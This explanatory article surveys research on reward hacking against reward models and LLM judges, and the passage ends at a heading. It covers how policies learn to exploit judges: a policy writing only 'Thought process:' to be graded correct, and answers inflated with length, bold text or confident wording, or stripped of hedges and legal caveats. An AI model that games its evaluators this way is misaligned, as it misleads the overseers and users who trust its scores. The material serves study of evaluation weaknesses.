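# Exploits Found Against Reward Models and Language Model Judges

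## Reward models, LLM judges and what counts as an exploit

Developers of large language models have to grade far more answers than people could read, so they leave much of the grading to other models. A reward model gives an answer a numerical score and is usually trained on human comparisons between answers. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade an answer, compare two answers, or check one against a reference. A judge that only decides whether an answer is correct is called a verifier. Developers use the scores to rank finished systems and to train new ones by making highly scored answers more likely. The language model whose answers the judge scores is called the policy.

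Learned judges make mistakes, some of which follow patterns that a policy can learn during training. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a training run in which the policy stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct. These openers are an exploit, meaning a kind of answer that raises the judge's score without a matching rise in real quality. Researchers also call this problem reward hacking, reward gaming or overoptimization, though the terms differ slightly in meaning.

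### Fitting a reward model to preferences

The training data for a reward model usually consist of pairs. Each pair holds a prompt, two answers to it, and a label for the answer that the annotator preferred. To turn such labels into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons. If the two answers have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, then

$$P(\text{answer 1 beats answer 2}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

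where σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%.

A reward model is typically a language model with an extra output that produces a single number. Training adjusts it to minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-)$ over all pairs, where $r^+$ is the score of the preferred answer and $r^-$ that of the rejected one, as *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) sets out. A pair ranked correctly by three points adds 0.05 to this loss, while one ranked wrongly by three points adds 3.05, so wrongly ranked pairs have the most influence on training.

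The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

The labels record which answer won but not why, which is the more important limitation for the study of exploits. A reward model can lower its loss by using any feature that separates winning answers from losing ones, whether that is correctness or tone. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that annotators judge under time pressure and particular instructions, and that one of them may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident. A reward model that learns to favor confidence from such labels has made no statistical mistake, because confidence does predict them.

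The training data are also limited. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts. A policy can easily write answers unlike any in a set of that size, and the reward model's scores for those answers are extrapolations.

### Three ways to set up an LLM judge

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described three set-ups that are still standard. In the simplest, the judge scores one answer at a time. A typical prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for a score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Other prompts include a rubric, or list of criteria. Scoring answers singly takes little compute, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may drift when a newer model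 replaces the judge.

A judge can also compare two answers and name the better one. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems compared, and the order of the answers can change the verdict. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed judges the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases. Claude-v1 was consistent in 24% and favoured whichever answer came first in 75%. These judges date from 2023, and the test was hard because the answers were nearly interchangeable.

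In the remaining set-up, the judge gets a reference answer to check against. This helps a good deal when the judge might otherwise be misled by the answer it is grading. Zheng and colleagues report that on ten mathematics questions, each presented in two orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times out of 20 with the default prompt and 3 times out of 20 with a reference. When asked separately, GPT-4 could solve at least some of the problems it had misgraded. Reinforcement learning on mathematics often uses the simplest form of this set-up, in which the judge takes a question, a reference and an answer and returns YES or NO, which becomes a reward of 1 or 0. A reference does not guarantee correct grading, since the judge that accepted "Thought process:" was of this type.

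### From a score to optimization pressure

Exploits matter because developers select answers, or train policies, to raise the score. A score that is only recorded does no harm. Optimization pressure is how hard developers select or train for a higher score.

Best-of-n is the simplest way to optimize for a judge's score. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, the judge scores them all, and the highest-scoring one is kept, with no change to the policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used n as high as 60,000 to study the effects of extreme selection.

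Preference optimization trains the policy on pairs of answers, each with a winner and a loser. It raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser without first fitting a separate reward model. When an LLM judge picks the winners in place of human annotators, the judge's biases enter training through the labels.

In reinforcement learning the policy writes answers, the judge scores them, the algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, and the cycle repeats with the updated policy. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a common version. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and gives each an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

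$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

In GRPO, if the judge accepts one answer out of eight, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts seven, each gets less than 0.4. If all eight get the same reward, the group gives no training signal. The advantage formula doesn't include correctness, so GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*.

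Many developers penalize the model being trained for moving far from the starting model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' distributions of answers. Best-of-n is naturally limited in how far it can move, because it only chooses among answers the policy already writes. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, so an answer that was rare at first can become the usual one.

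### Errors, biases and exploits

Showing that a judge is wrong requires a more trustworthy measure to compare it with, called a gold standard, and studies differ in which one they use. Zheng and colleagues used human votes. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) used a rule-based program that compares a final numerical answer with the reference, and the program agreed with a blind check by hand on 195 of 200 answers. A gold standard is more trustworthy than the judge, but it is still an imperfect measure of what people want.

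Some grading errors are just noise. Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers (its false-positive rate) and rejects 10% of correct ones, regardless of what the answers contain. A correct answer then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7, but correct answers still score higher, and no kind of wrong answer scores better than another. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found that moderate noise of this sort delayed training on arithmetic problems but had little effect on the final result.

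A judge has a bias when it systematically prefers some feature that does not make an answer better. A policy may have no way to exploit that bias. The preference for the first of two answers is a large bias, but a policy cannot control the order in which the answers appear. It can exploit a preference for long answers by writing longer ones.

An exploit needs a feature that the policy can put into its answers and that the judge overrewards. Training can then raise the judge's error rate. In one experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier wrongly accepted answers that were close to the right number. The false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps, after which almost every answer earned full reward and progress stalled. The error rate before training was a poor predictor of this result because it was averaged over answers that the policy soon stopped giving.

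Counting exploits in training runs requires a stricter test than whether the judge accepted something wrong. Lyu and colleagues count a pattern as exploited only if it is wrong by the gold standard, the judge accepts it, and its share of the policy's outputs is at least five percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive checks. The comparison with the starting level keeps the judge's initial errors out of the count.

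### How exploits come to light

Researchers find exploits during training, by designing probes, or through automated search. Zhao and colleagues used all three. They found the phrase "Thought process:" when a training run collapsed, tested ten such phrases and symbols on a range of judges, and then explored ways to find more automatically.

A training run gives the most direct evidence that an exploit matters, because it shows that a policy reached the exploit with an ordinary algorithm and that the rewards were enough to change what the policy writes. But a run gives little evidence about exploits the policy did not reach. Once one pattern fills the outputs, others have few chances to appear, and a different starting policy might have found a different exploit. This evidence is also lopsided, since 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey use a model from the Qwen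 family. Some exploits are also much easier to notice than others. A policy that writes only "Solution" is obvious, but one that has become a little more assertive appears to be improving in the training log unless somebody checks it against a gold standard.

In a probe, researchers write the suspect answers themselves and measure how often the judge accepts them or how far the score moves. They can change one feature at a time and easily compare a dozen judges, which makes probes the best way to measure the size of a bias. But probes cover only the exploits researchers thought to try, and they don't measure how often a policy would write such answers. Lyu and colleagues cite a judge that failed probes at high rates but was not exploited in training, although a more accurate verifier built from it was.

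In automated search, an algorithm generates candidate phrases and keeps those that change the verdict. It can find weaknesses that no researcher would have guessed, and it gives some idea of the worst case. That worst case may be a string that no policy would ever produce, so Gupta and Joshi treat the rates from one such search as an upper bound. A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence that a model can't be exploited. Their survey includes a reward model for individual reasoning steps that resisted gradient-based attacks, which use the model's internals to guide the search, but that a policy still exploited in reinforcement learning.

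### A worked example: the best of 16 answers

A small calculation shows how much a harmless-looking bias can reduce the benefit of picking the highest-scoring answer. Suppose a judge's score is an answer's quality plus its length, where the two are independent and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The policy writes 16 answers, and the one with the highest score is kept.

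In this example, a judge scores each of 16 answers by adding its quality and length, which are independent standard normal variables, and picks the highest. The highest of 16 standard normal draws is on average about 1.77 above the mean, by the formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. The sum of quality and length has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, so the winning score is on average about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5 above the mean. Quality and length each contribute 1.25, so half of the apparent improvement comes from length. If the judge scored quality alone, the quality of its chosen answer would be about 1.77 above the mean on average.

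The even split is a special case of a result from Gao and colleagues, who show that under these assumptions the gain divides in proportion to the variances. If the variance of length were three times as large, selection would raise the score by 3.5, of which only 0.9 would be quality. If the policy wrote every answer to the same length, the judge would be just as biased, but the bias would add nothing to the gain from selection.

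Using bell curves simplifies the example, but perhaps not badly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the preferences of a 70-billion-parameter gold standard. Optimizing against these models produced gains much like those from picking among independent normal draws with noisy comparisons. This supports the general shape of the example, but not its assumption that length is independent of quality.

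Quality still rises here, and it would keep rising with 1,000 answers or a million, though more slowly than the score. In real experiments, quality can eventually fall, either because the extra length does damage or because the link between score and quality breaks down at the extremes. Gao and colleagues suggest how that link might break down. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher at any length, and selection then favors answers so long that the pattern no longer holds.

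Changing the reader's benefit to quality minus half the square of length adds damage to the example, because answers far from the typical length are now a nuisance. The judge stays the same. The expected benefit now peaks at around ten candidates, about 0.66 above that of an answer picked at random. At 1,000 candidates, it is about 0.1 below that of a random answer, even though the judge's score has kept rising.

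Aouad and colleagues define overoptimization as the regime where a higher score means a lower true reward. The first version of the example has no overoptimization, but it still contains an exploit in the wider sense, because a user who trusted the score would believe the answers had improved twice as much as they really had.

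## Length, formatting and writing style

The best-of-16 example assumed a judge that gives extra points for length. Real reward models learn a similar preference from their training labels, because annotators often prefer the fuller of two answers. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) examines a set of dialogues that the AI company Anthropic published for training assistants, and reports that the preferred answer is longer in 58% of pairs and shorter in 40%.

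Length therefore predicts the label, though weakly. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that picking the longer answer matched the label for 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs in three preference datasets. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that could detect only which answer is longer would minimize its loss by scoring the longer answer ln(0.557/0.443) = 0.23 points higher on the first dataset and 0.54 points higher on the last.

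Reward models favor longer answers much more strongly than the labels do. Singhal and colleagues measured the correlation between score and length within sets of eight answers to the same prompt, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. The correlation was highest, at 0.72, on the dataset where the labels favored length least, probably because the other signs of quality in that dataset are hard to learn. Its reward model agreed with only 61.5% of the labels, compared with 55.7% for always picking the longer answer.

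The researchers also tracked individual training pairs over several passes through the data. For most pairs, the gap between the two scores stayed near zero, so the model had hardly learned to tell the answers apart. Where the gap was large, the longer answer usually scored higher, whether or not the model had ranked the pair correctly. A small set of easy pairs seems to teach the model to favor longer answers before it learns much else.

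Overall accuracy hides the bias toward longer answers. The 7-billion-parameter reward model that Zhao, Cai and colleagues trained on the Anthropic dialogues matched 71% of the labels overall, but 80% when the preferred answer was longer and 59% when it was shorter. Its scores rose steadily with length up to about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), more slowly up to 200, and showed no clear trend after that.

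### How much of the reward gain came from length

Singhal and colleagues then measured how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning came only from longer answers. They took 7-billion-parameter Llama models already fine-tuned on example answers and trained them with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The three datasets got their labels in different ways. WebGPT has human judgments of long answers to general questions, and Stack has upvotes on technical answers from Stack Exchange. For RLCD, a language model wrote both answers in each pair, with prompts that steered one towards being unhelpful.

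To separate length from everything else, the researchers sorted answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared scores only within each bucket. They call the result the non-length reward gain:

$$\text{NRG} = \sum_b w_b\left(\bar r_b^{\text{ after}} - \bar r_b^{\text{ before}}\right)$$

Here $\bar r_b$ is the average score in bucket $b$, and $w_b$ is the bucket's share of all the answers. The calculation excludes any gain from moving into buckets of longer answers.

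| Dataset | Average tokens, before → after | Total reward gain | Gain at equal length | Share not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because so few answers after training were as short as the old ones. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, the two sets overlapped more in length and the share rose to 15%, but length still accounted for most of the gain. Stack may look better partly because its answers started close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

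These results measure only what the reward model rewards, so they don't prove that the longer answers were worse. As an outside check, Singhal and colleagues used language models to simulate human annotators. The simulated annotators preferred the trained policy to the starting model in 58% of comparisons on WebGPT, 58% on Stack and 63% on RLCD.

The researchers then threw out the reward model and trained with a formula that looks only at length:

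$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The target length $L$ was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The win rates were 56%, 59% and 64%, so the learned reward models did no better overall than a reward based only on token count.

A preference for long answers among the simulated annotators can't fully explain the length-trained policy's win rate. The longest of eight answers from the starting WebGPT model won only 48% of the time, even though these answers averaged 141 tokens and the length-trained policy's averaged 118. Training for length had therefore changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty made the policy fill the extra space with description instead of repetition. In line with this, the win rate fell to 53% without the penalty. It remains unclear whether the extra length is an exploit, because the gold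 standard is a group of language models that may themselves have a length bias.

### Lists, bold text and emojis

Judges overreward other features besides length. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, studied seven patterns: long answers, bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an agreeable opening such as "Sure". In existing preference data, GPT-4 favored all seven. Human voters favored all but emojis and links, typically less strongly than GPT-4 did.

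Such counts could mislead if better models also format more. To isolate the effect of formatting, Zhang and colleagues removed each pattern from answers that contained it and had judges compare the two versions, using 200 pairs per pattern. The numbers below are the percentage of wins for the version with the pattern, counting a tie as half a win. A judge that ignored the pattern would produce a result of about 50%.

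| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (LLM judge) | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Skywork-Critic (LLM judge) | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| FsfairX (reward model) | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| ArmoRM (reward model) | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 28.5 |

All four strongly favor bold text. Their preference for emojis ranges from 97% to 15%, so a policy that learned to add emojis for one judge would lose points with another. A preference above or below 50% can be reasonable, since removing a link takes away information and a list can make a set of steps easier to follow. GPT-4's preference is harder to defend in one of the paper's examples, where two models were asked to pick a category for a news headline. Both answered "Arts & Culture", and GPT-4 preferred the answer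 in bold.

Formatting can also reverse a judge's preference between two different answers. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two answers to a question about the shadow of a 60-meter building. It preferred answer B until they put parts of answer A in bold. Both answers gave the correct length of 148.51 meters, so the reversal didn't make GPT-4 choose a wrong answer.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example in which the reward model FsfairX scores a false answer above a correct one. The question is why leaves change color. The false answer, which is long and has bold text and several paragraphs, invents an "autumn hormone" and scores −3.0312. The correct answer is short and plain and scores −3.0468. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap implies a 50.4% chance that the false answer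 is better. But best-of-n picks the highest-scoring answer however small its lead, so even a slight bonus for formatting can decide the result.

Shinoda and colleagues track five style features that a program can count. They had three reward models label pairs of answers, then trained Google's language model Gemma-2-9B on each set of labels using DPO (direct preference optimization). The table gives the average for each feature in Gemma's answers to MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chat models.

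| Feature | Counting rule | Before | GRM (2B) | FsfairX (7B) | INF (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Characters | 1,323 | 1,538 | 1,612 | 1,669 |
| Paragraph breaks | Blank lines | 7.80 | 8.62 | 7.85 | 8.06 |
| Overlap with the question | Shared tokens divided by tokens in the answer | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Exclamation marks | Number of "!" | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Bold text | Double asterisks, the markup for bold | 14.82 | 21.22 | 18.64 | 19.77 |

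Length and bold text increased with all three reward models, while the other features changed little or rose with some models and fell with others. With FsfairX, exclamation marks became rarer, which fits its low score for them in the test by Zhang and colleagues. Its benchmark accuracy would have led us to expect the opposite, since FsfairX was right on 91% of pairs where the better answer had more exclamation marks and on 71% where it had fewer. Longer answers probably contain more exclamation marks, so a preference for length can look like a preference for exclamation marks in this comparison. Editing one feature at a time, as Zhang and colleagues did, is a safer test.

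Larger reward models can still be swayed by style. INF, with 70 billion parameters, was the top model on the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2025. On another benchmark, RM-Bench, Shinoda and colleagues found that it picked the better answer 93% of the time when that answer was more stylish, but 52% of the time when the worse answer was more stylish.

### A few hundred training pairs are enough

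Zhang and colleagues also tested how much biased data it takes to create such a preference. They took 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by GPT-4, and deleted every example that contained the pattern under study. A reward model trained on the remaining data was close to neutral, with a win rate of 57.5% for bold text and 51% for lists. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had the pattern and the other was the same answer without it.

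Adding 0.7% of such pairs raised the win rate for bold text to 88%. For lists, adding 0.14% raised it to 71.5%, and 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. Given the size of the original dataset, 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. So few pairs can have this effect because the two answers in each pair differ only in formatting, so the model can use nothing else to predict the label. The cleaned dataset also had no examples in which a formatted answer lost. An ordinary dataset, where many losing answers contain bold text, might be harder to bias.

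The policies then exploited the preference. The researchers gave Llama-3-8B models prompts from UltraFeedback, ranked the answers with the biased reward models, and trained the policies with DPO on the best and worst answer to each prompt. One version used all 60,000 prompts in a single round, and the other used three rounds of 20,000, with new answers from the updated policy each time.

After one round of 20,000 prompts, the second policy formatted about as heavily as the one trained on all 60,000 at once, and its formatting increased further in later rounds. PPO, which also trains on fresh answers, likewise produced more formatting than the single round. Zhang and colleagues report that best-of-n sampling exploits the same preferences. More answers from the old policy seem to add little, whereas each fresh batch comes from a policy that already formats more.

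Deleting the obvious examples from the training data did not make the reward model fully neutral. When the researchers used it to train a Llama model that already favored bold text and lists, the Llama model used both more often.

### Newer reward models can penalize length

Developers have known about length bias for years, and several have curated their training data to remove it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for this bias. One is a 2023 model built on DeBERTa, an older and smaller kind of language model. The other four are recent and include Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time.

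Their test for length uses grade-school mathematics problems, because a solution can be made longer without changing its final answer. For each problem, they had a Llama model write many solutions and took one correct and one incorrect, averaging 171 and 184 words. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be much wordier, averaging 477 words. The reward model has to score the correct solution above the incorrect one, first using the concise version of the correct solution and then the verbose one. If length made no difference, its accuracy would be the same both times.

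| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

DeBERTa can't distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones here when they are of similar length. Its 84% in the other column comes almost entirely from picking the longer text. The four newer models favor shorter text instead. AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the wrong solution above the correct one 19% of the time when the correct one was concise, and 44% of the time when it was verbose. Fein and colleagues call this overcorrection, because the attempt to remove a preference for long answers has left a preference for short ones.

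The test includes no verbose wrong answer, though, and the rewriting may have added clumsy padding or even mistakes that a judge could reasonably mark down. Other measurements in the same paper suggest that the newer models do not penalize length in general. Across the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, all four still tend to score longer answers higher, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, against 0.61 for DeBERTa. When Fein and colleagues sampled 64 ordinary solutions to the same mathematics problem, the correlation between score and length was between −0.02 and 0.03 for the newer models and 0.30 for DeBERTa. So the penalty appears when someone has deliberately inflated an answer to almost three times its length, while normal variation in length between solutions barely affects the score.

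### The style of particular language models

Fein and colleagues also report a less visible preference, for text that resembles the writing of certain language models. They measure resemblance by how predictable an answer is. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and it tends to assign higher ones to text like its own. For each of ten models they computed $s_m(y \mid x)$, the log-probability per byte that model $m$ gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$, and subtracted the median for the other nine:

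$$\Delta s_m(x, y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p(y \mid x)$$

Taking the difference removes much of what makes a text predictable to every model. A high value means the answer reads more like model $m$ than like the rest. The researchers then correlated this value with the reward for 4,800 answers from 24 models.

The correlations were weak on average, between 0.08 and 0.12 in absolute value, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in how the answers rank, but some were much larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text resembling Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The highest corresponds to about 14% of the variation.

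The reward models did not consistently favor the language models they were built from. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B gave slightly lower scores to text resembling Qwen3-0.6B, its own base. Skywork-Llama-8B favored the style of its base, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (0.19), but favored that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more (0.25).

Fein and colleagues interpret these correlations as evidence that style contaminates the reward. That may be partly right, but the analysis does not control for answer quality. If Qwen2.5 writes better answers than Llama 2, a good judge would also show a positive correlation for Qwen2.5 and a negative one for Llama 2. The finding still matters for training, because a policy can learn another model's phrasing without getting better at the task.

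### The order of the options

A reward model scores one answer at a time, so it can't favor the first of two answers as some LLM judges do. But Fein and colleagues found that when a question lists several options, the score for choosing the correct one depends partly on where it appears in the list.

They moved the correct option through positions A to D and checked how often each reward model scored it highest. For DeBERTa, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions was between 15 and 28 percentage points, depending on the dataset. For the newer models, it was between 0.8 and 17 points. The effect also appeared when the options were listed in an ordinary sentence ("The answer is either ..."). On mathematics questions in that form, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last. On BigBench, a collection of varied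 reasoning tasks, its accuracy was the same in both cases. DeBERTa favored the last option, while the other four models tended to favor the first.

A policy can't reorder the options, but it picks the answer, so when it is unsure, it could raise its average score by choosing the first option more often. Fein and colleagues warn that training could teach policies this habit, but they did not train any to test this.

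### When length is a sign of quality

A longer answer is often better, for example when someone asks for a detailed explanation. Zhao, Cai and colleagues point out that people usually rate a thorough answer with supporting evidence above a brief, vague one. They leave open whether the true correlation between length and human preference is zero. Debiasing methods that push the correlation between length and reward to zero, such as ODIN, may therefore remove some of what people want.

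Fein and colleagues set a narrower target than overall neutrality about length. They require only that a reward model not prefer a wrong answer to a right one just because the wrong one is wordier. This works well for arithmetic, where correctness is easy to hold fixed. It is much harder to apply to advice or an essay, because a longer version usually contains different content, and someone has to judge whether the additions are worth reading.

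The measured length bias can depend on which correlation is used. A correlation across all prompts mixes the judge's bias with the fact that some questions need longer answers. A correlation among answers to the same prompt avoids this and is closer to what best-of-n does. Fein and colleagues tested an earlier correction method that cut the correlation across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04 on average but left the same-prompt correlation at 0.12, slightly above its starting value of 0.10.

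A reasonable preference in the training data can still cause problems later. Zhang and colleagues make this point about formatting, which people may like. A policy can add bold text more easily than it can improve the content, so training under a judge that rewards both will tend to produce more bold text first.

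## Wrong answers that look well supported

A policy can make the claims in an answer look better supported by stating them more confidently, citing an authority, showing some working, or using wording that matches the rubric. These features usually go with better answers, but a wrong answer can have them too.

A judge that can't check a claim has to rely on such signs, and before training they carry real information. Suppose a policy is right half the time, and writes confidently in 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The probability that a confident answer is correct is

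$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = \frac{2}{3}$$

whereas a hedged answer is correct only a quarter of the time. A judge that knows nothing about the subject does better by scoring confident answers higher. But a policy can learn a confident tone much faster than it can learn the subject. Once every answer sounds confident, tone no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. The average score has gone up, and accuracy is still 50%.

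### Confidence

Fein and colleagues measured how their five reward models treat an admission of doubt. They took questions from four datasets covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and worded each answer in two ways. One version begins "The answer is" and the other "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They argue that a reward model capable of the task should rank the versions like this:

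$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

Here C stands for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one, and U for an admission of doubt. Admitting doubt may lower a correct answer's score, because it gives the reader less guidance, but it should raise a wrong answer's score, because it warns the reader. No wrong answer should score higher than a correct one, however the two are worded.

Contrary to this order, the reward models usually scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged wrong one, and often above a hedged correct one. The ranges below show the lowest and highest values across the four datasets.

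| Reward model | Hedged wrong beats direct wrong | Hedged correct beats direct wrong | Average accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27–39% | 32–46% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2–10% | 24–32% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3–24% | 47–63% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 6–63% | 35–78% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1–10% | 27–67% | 27.1 points |

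Across the five models, hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Even Skywork-Llama-8B, which topped the leaderboard, scored a direct wrong answer higher than a hedged correct one in almost three out of four pairs on the mathematics questions. DeBERTa's accuracy dropped the least, but it was close to guessing even without the hedge, so it had little room to fall.

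A reward model's preference for directness would be defensible if it applied only to answers the model could identify as correct. To test this, Fein and colleagues separated the questions each model got right when the answers contained no hedging from those it got wrong. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version of the correct answer 100% of the time in both groups. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, it did so for 99.7% of the questions it had got right and 98.6% of those it had got wrong, so its preference barely depended on whether it could identify the correct answer.

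The one clear exception is AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong options. It scored the direct version higher 85% of the time on questions it got right and 24% of the time on those it got wrong. It also scored a hedged wrong answer above a direct one in 63% of pairs, which is the behavior Fein and colleagues were looking for. So a reward model can learn to score hedging appropriately, though this one did so on only one of the four datasets.

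In a related test, the researchers added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and checked whether the label a reward model preferred correlated with its own success on the question. The correlation ranged from 0.00 for DeBERTa to 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, so the preferred label poorly predicts whether the model is right.

Both tests are probes in which nobody trained a policy against the scores, and the first used only one hedging phrase. But a policy could easily exploit this bias, since it can delete an expression of doubt without knowing the answer.

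### Authority and missing caveats

In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built a test set, RewardHackBench, to evaluate a way of repairing reward models. Each of its 1,203 pairs contains a sound answer and a faulty one to the same question. Some of the faulty answers leave out caveats, which are often part of the correct answer in legal advice.

Two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and sound answers for 784 of the pairs, which cover law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each sound answer to introduce one specific fault, keeping its length and structure. Three law students reviewed the results under the attorneys' supervision. The faulty answers are only about 1% longer on average, so length bias can't explain why a reward model would prefer them. The other 419 pairs cover general questions and come from LLMBar, an existing test for judges.

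The faulty answers in the professional pairs fall into three groups. Some invoke fake or unsupported authority. Others have broken reasoning, for example by leaving out a required element. The rest are sycophantic, including answers that agree too readily with the user and answers with their caveats removed. In the general pairs, the faulty answer either addresses a related but different question or has a flaw hidden by polished writing.

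The table shows how often each reward model scored the sound answer higher on the 967 pairs that Liu and colleagues set aside for testing. It includes only the results for missing caveats from the sycophantic group.

| Reward model | Fake authority | Broken reasoning | Missing caveats | Different question | Polished but flawed | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 (0.6B) | 57% | 74% | 71% | 52% | 76% | 68% |
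| InternLM2 (1.8B) | 90% | 66% | 74% | 52% | 79% | 70% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 55% | 84% | 21% | 89% | 80% | 74% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 78% | 89% | 76% | 81% | 84% | 83% |
| RM-Mistral (7B) | 84% | 79% | 57% | 47% | 72% | 71% |
| FsfairX (8B) | 81% | 79% | 40% | 54% | 76% | 72% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 (8B) | 72% | 84% | 63% | 92% | 84% | 84% |
| InternLM2 (20B) | 84% | 81% | 77% | 67% | 88% | 80% |

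Missing caveats produced the worst single result. GRM preferred the properly qualified answer in only 21% of pairs, and FsfairX in 40%. This fits the hedging results but is arguably more serious, because these caveats are things a lawyer would want the client to read, while the hedge in the test by Fein and colleagues was a stock phrase with no content.

Two of the eight reward models did little better than guessing when tested with fake authority. The models can't look up citations, so they can only use what they learned in training and how the text reads, and a made-up source may read much like a real one. On one of the three kinds of fake authority tested, the share of correct choices ranged from 34% for the smallest Skywork model to 98% for the largest InternLM2 model.

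Larger models aren't reliably better at detecting these faults. The InternLM2 model with 20 billion parameters did worse on fake authority than the one with 1.8 billion. GRM is among the best at detecting that an answer addresses the wrong question but by far the worst at detecting missing caveats, so its overall score of 74% is a poor guide to its performance on either. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, because each kind of professional fault has only about 70 test pairs, which gives a margin of error of around ten points for a single model.

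As with other probes, these scores don't show how often a policy would produce such faults.

### Reasoning that looks correct

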